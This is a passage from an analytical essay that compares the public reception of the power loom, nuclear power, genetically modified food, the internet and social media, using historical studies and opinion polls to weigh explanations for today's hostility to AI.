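The government took the employers' side. In 1812 Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death and the government sent thousands of soldiers to the textile districts, and in January 1813 the authorities hanged 17 men at York. Workers had few peaceful alternatives. Fewer than one man in ten could vote before 1832, and the law banned workers from bargaining together. Factory owners, meanwhile, quietly agreed not to hire people who had quit one another's mills. Weavers petitioned Parliament about their wages, and when it did little, many began to demand the vote, so within a few years a grievance about money had turned into one about power. In August 1819 troops broke up a meeting of perhaps 60,000 people in Manchester, killing several, in what became known as the Peterloo Massacre.

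Weavers also cared about status. The historian E. P. Thompson described going into the mill as a fall from independence, however poor, to being somebody's servant. At home a weaver decided when to work, and the family could talk and sing at the loom. By 1820 weavers earned a fifth less than factory workers, yet many still worked at home. Most probably had no choice because there were so few factory jobs, but some did turn down better pay to keep their independence. They took pride in their craft and way of life rather than in being human, so their pride resembles the illustrator's feelings about her work more than the "Copernican trauma" Bratton describes.

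### Why it is hard to tell a replacing machine in advance

Spinning machines were about as clear a case of replacing technology as possible, since they eliminated more than 99 percent of the work. Workers accepted them because there was other work to do. *Book review*, an essay on Frey's book, argues that his line between replacing and enabling technologies is blurry for this reason. A machine that replaces workers in one industry lowers that industry's prices, which can create jobs in another, so whether it counts as replacing or enabling depends on the rest of the economy.

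The riots named after the fictional Captain Swing, in which farm workers in the 1830s wrecked threshing machines, provide better evidence than any single industry can. *Rage against the Machines* (Caprettini and Voth, 2020) compared English parishes and found more riots where farmers had adopted the machines. That alone might only mean that farmers bought machines in places that were already tense. The paper therefore used the share of heavy soil in each parish, which made farmers more likely to buy the machines but shouldn't otherwise have made anyone riot. The machines still proved to be an important cause. Workers rioted less where they could find other jobs, and the machines had a stronger effect where landowners had enclosed the common land and left people poorer. In an interview for the American Economic Association, Voth compared the unrest to a wildfire, saying that someone will always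 throw a match, so the real question is why the forest was dry.

A more useful version of Frey's theory is that people resist a machine when they have nothing to fall back on. It also explains why forecasts go wrong. The economist David Ricardo told the House of Commons in 1819 that machinery didn't reduce the demand for labour, but he retracted this in a chapter published two years later. Acemoglu and Johnson think he based his first view on spinning and changed it after seeing what happened to the weavers. People who expect AI to create as many jobs as earlier inventions did may be repeating his first mistake, though those who expect it to ruin office workers as the loom ruined weavers may be relying too heavily on one bad case.

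### Dread, and food that did nothing for shoppers

Nuclear power put few people out of work, so lost income can't explain the opposition to it. In Pew Research Center's *1999 Millennium Survey* (1999), 48 percent of Americans called the development of nuclear energy a change for the better and 30 percent a change for the worse. For computers, the figures were 87 and 8 percent.

The psychologist Paul Slovic offered an explanation in *Perception of Risk*, a 1987 article in *Science*. He and his colleagues had asked people to rate dozens of hazards on qualities such as whether exposure was voluntary, whether victims could control it and whether scientists understood it. The ratings clustered into two groups. One, which Slovic called "dread", covers hazards that people see as uncontrollable, catastrophic and deadly. The other covers hazards that are new, invisible, poorly understood or slow to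 cause harm. The more dread a hazard inspired, the riskier people thought it was and the more strictly they wanted governments to regulate it.

Experts judged risk mostly by the number of deaths a year. In one comparison of 30 activities and technologies, members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, ranked nuclear power as the riskiest, while experts ranked it 20th. The accident at the Three Mile Island reactor in 1979 killed nobody at the time, but it did enormous damage to the nuclear industry.

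Slovic rejected the view that this shows the public is irrational, and the details support him. Dread tends to accompany involuntary exposure and an unfair split of risks and benefits. Someone who lives beside a reactor bears a risk she didn't choose, for the same electricity a coal plant would supply. The US agency that promoted nuclear power also regulated it until 1974, and a 1957 law limited what companies would have to pay after an accident. So unequal gains and unequal power can make a hazard feel more dangerous, and the strong link between fear of AI and support for slowing it may partly reflect both.

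AI largely fits Slovic's description of a frightening technology. It is new, even its makers struggle to explain how it works, few people feel they control it, and some experts warn of catastrophe. But unlike nuclear reactors, AI is something people use directly every day, and familiarity usually makes a hazard seem smaller.

Genetically modified food came to Europe in 1996, when American exporters shipped modified soya mixed with ordinary soya, so shoppers couldn't tell which they were eating. The crops helped farmers control weeds and earned money for the companies that sold the seeds, but they didn't make the food tastier, healthier or noticeably cheaper. European Union governments effectively stopped approving new modified crops from 1998 to 2004.

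George Gaskell and colleagues' *GM Foods and the Misperception of Risk Perception* (2004) used a European Union survey to test whether people objected to genetically modified food because they saw no benefit for themselves. Some respondents weighed risks against benefits, while others judged the food mainly by its benefits, and its perceived risks made little difference to them. The researchers concluded that the lack of benefits explained the rejection better than fear did, so reassuring people about safety would not change many minds. But the survey was done at one time, so it can't show whether people saw no benefit before they came to dislike the food. Those who disliked it for other reasons may have been slower to see anything good in it.

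In auction experiments that Jayson Lusk and colleagues held in the United States, England and France, people also demanded less money to eat genetically modified food after reading about its possible benefits for health, the environment or poor countries. From 1996, two British supermarkets sold purée made from modified tomatoes, clearly labelled and cheaper than the ordinary kind. It sold well until the wider row over modified food a few years later. Shoppers could easily avoid the purée if they wanted to, so its success doesn't show whether price or choice mattered more. Europe had also just been through the mad cow disease scandal, which gave people good reason to doubt officials who said that food was safe.

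### The internet made a few people very rich, and people liked it

The early internet is the hardest case for the claim that unequal gains provoke backlash. It created some of the largest fortunes in history, yet in the 1999 survey reported in Pew Research Center's *Technology Triumphs, Morality Falters*, 69 percent called it a change for the better, 18 percent a change for the worse, and 7 percent said it hadn't made much difference (789 respondents, margin of error about 3.6 points). For email, 71 percent saw a change for the better and 9 percent a change for the worse. Younger people were more favorable to the internet, with approval at 75 percent among those under 50 and 51 percent among those 65 and over, whereas adults under 30 are now among the most hostile to AI.

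So highly concentrated gains don't always cause a backlash, and there are several possible reasons why the internet escaped one:

- Users got something obvious out of it, such as free email, and could ignore it if they wanted to.
- No single company ran it, and anyone with a little patience could set up a website.
- The economy was booming, with unemployment around 4 percent. In the same survey 69 percent called mutual funds a change for the better and 3 percent a change for the worse, so many Americans may have felt that they had a share in the stock market's rise.
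- The largest fortunes came later. In 1999 Google was a year old and Facebook didn't exist.

The internet is a weaker counterexample than it looks because the concentration of wealth it produced had barely begun in 1999, so people couldn't yet resent it. AI's critics have now watched the internet's winners for 25 years.

Public opinion of the internet eventually worsened. Since 2000, a research centre at the University of Southern California has asked Americans whether communications technology has made the world better, worse or neither. According to Cole, in *Does the internet make the world a better place?*, the share answering "better" fell from 65 percent in 2000 to 56 percent in 2009, 51 percent in 2013 and 41 percent in 2023. He attributes the decline to lost privacy, scams, the bullying of teenagers, misinformation and political hostility. This is his own interpretation, but he doesn't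 list inequality as a cause. People seem to have turned against the internet and social media more because of the harm to users and politics than because of who got rich.

### How tech companies lost their goodwill

People welcomed social media companies warmly at first, and tech companies in general were popular for years before opinion of them fell sharply. In 2015, 71 percent of Americans thought tech companies had a positive effect on the country and 17 percent a negative one. By July 2019 the figures were 50 and 33 percent, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans have become much less positive about tech companies' impact on the U.S.* (2019). Gallup and Knight Foundation's *Techlash?* reports a similar fall in positive views of the internet industry, from 60 percent in 2015 to 43 percent in 2019.

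The later figures come from a different Pew series. Its 2019 figure, 58 percent positive in each party, is higher than the earlier series' figure for that year, so joining the two would show a false trend.

| Positive about tech companies (later Pew series) | 2019 % | 2022 % | January 2024 % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 58 | 58 | 58 |
| Republicans | 58 | 40 | 49 |

Pew Research Center's *Anti-corporate sentiment in U.S. is now widespread in both parties* (2022) reports that 49 percent of the public viewed technology companies positively and 47 percent negatively in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release. Nadeem's *Small and large businesses, banks, and technology companies* (2024) found that Republicans had regained some of their lost goodwill toward these companies by January 2024. Construction Reporter's *Americans Unhappy with Corporations and Banks, But Remain Supportive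 of Small Businesses* lists tech companies among the institutions that 53 to 59 percent of all adults rated positively in that survey.

Krugman and Diehl are right that AI arrived when the tech industry's reputation was poor, but lost trust in the industry doesn't explain when opinion turned against AI. Democrats' opinion of tech companies was the same in 2019, 2022 and 2024, yet the share of them who were mainly concerned about AI rose by 15 points between 2021 and 2023. The public as a whole became a little more positive about tech companies while becoming much more worried about AI.

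Distrust may still have made people more willing to believe bad news about AI. Digital Native mentions studies in which countries that viewed social media more favourably when ChatGPT came out took to AI more readily. A country's general attitude to change could explain both.

A narrower complaint, about tech companies' political power, kept growing. In February 2024, 78 percent of Americans thought social media companies had too much power and influence in politics, up from 72 percent in 2020, according to the Benton Institute's *Americans' Views of Technology Companies* (2024). People can think a company does some good and still resent its power, which fits the claim that unequal power provokes backlash.

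### Is hostility to AI exceptional?

Krugman disputes Pew's remark that people often meet new technology with curiosity and scepticism. He argues that Americans have generally greeted emerging technologies with optimism, which makes the intensity of the AI backlash "special". There are also plenty of examples to support the opposite view, that new technology always meets fear. Digital Native lists Socrates's criticism of writing, a Swiss scientist's worry about the flood of printed books, and early criticism of newspapers, the phonograph and television.

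Those examples show that some people always object to a new technology, but not that the wider public does. We have no polls of the Athenians. By 1999, 91 percent of Americans thought the car had been a change for the better and 73 percent thought so of television, though people had had decades to warm to both. Digital Native's writer, an investor in start-ups, also concedes that feeling about AI has gone beyond the usual scepticism into hostility.

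Krugman's comparison of AI with computers, the internet and tech companies also leaves out science in the 1999 survey that people liked much less. Only 43 percent called fertility drugs a change for the better, and 15 percent said the same of cloning sheep. His 2015 figure measures opinion of tech companies rather than of a technology.

The fairest way to compare technologies is to ask the same people the same question about each one. YouGov's *Technology and Its Effects* (2026) did this in February with 2,177 adult citizens from its opt-in panel.

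| Technology | Good for society % | Bad for society % | Good for own life % | Bad for own life % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computers | 76 | 5 | 72 | 5 |
| The internet | 66 | 16 | 72 | 8 |
| Smartphones | 61 | 21 | 65 | 13 |
| Television | 57 | 15 | 55 | 9 |
| AI | 29 | 44 | 30 | 26 |
| Social media | 26 | 53 | 35 | 30 |

AI is far less popular than most digital technologies but slightly more popular than social media. People turned against AI much sooner, though. Social media took most of two decades to become this unpopular, and people used it heavily for most of that time. Most Americans became wary of AI within a year of ChatGPT's release, before most of them had tried it. Genetically modified food in Europe is a closer parallel, because people there also turned against it early, based largely on what they had heard.

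Krugman is right if he means that Americans have rarely disliked a digital technology so soon, but nuclear power and genetically modified food are counterexamples if he means new technology in general. The view that all new technology meets fear is weaker still, because the internet was very popular when it was about as widespread as chatbots are now.

### What five cases can support

The table sets the power loom beside the four later technologies. The entries simplify a great deal.

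| Technology | Who gained | Who decided | Was human status at stake? | Reception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power loom | Mill owners, and buyers of cheaper cloth | Owners, with the state behind them | Craftsmen's status, yes | Resisted |
| Nuclear power | Utilities and their suppliers, with little visible gain for customers | Government agencies and utilities | No | Favoured at first, resisted from the 1970s |
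| Modified food in Europe | Seed companies and farmers | Companies and regulators | No, though some people saw it as tampering with nature | Resisted |
| Early internet | Founders, investors and users | Mostly users | No | Welcomed |
| Social media | Owners and users | Users chose to join, and companies set the rules | No | Welcomed, then resented |

Lack of choice seems to fit best, because people couldn't easily avoid the three technologies that met organised resistance and could avoid the two that had a warm welcome. But a match like this can easily be luck. There are ten ways to pick three cases out of five, so an irrelevant feature present in three cases has a one in ten chance of matching the three resisted ones exactly. Anyone who tries three such features has a 27 percent chance (1 − 0.9³) of finding at least one perfect match. Whoever fills in the table also knows how each story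 ended, so they could easily describe a case in a way that fits.

These cases are also the famous ones, and technologies that met little resistance tend to get less attention. The dishwasher replaced a lot of work and upset hardly anyone, partly because few people were paid to do that work.

A handful of cases can still disprove a sweeping rule. The internet shows that people don't always reject technologies whose gains go mainly to a few, and nuclear power shows that a technology can meet fierce resistance without threatening jobs. But we can't tell from these cases how much each cause contributes to hostility to AI, which combines the loom's threat to incomes with some of the dread of nuclear power and much of the internet's usefulness.

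The earlier technologies offer the least evidence about human centrality. None of the five machines could hold a conversation or write a poem, so they don't show how people react to a rival in the things they consider most human. The closest case in the 1999 survey is probably cloning, which threatened nobody's job. It had the worst ratio of "better" to "worse" answers among the scientific advances of the 1990s, at 15 to 49, and majorities of highly religious Americans disapproved. Sixty-two percent of women were opposed, compared with 36 percent of men. Many people evidently can dislike a technology for what it seems to do to the natural order, but cloning was also new, strange and hard to understand, which by Slovic's account would be enough to make people uneasy.
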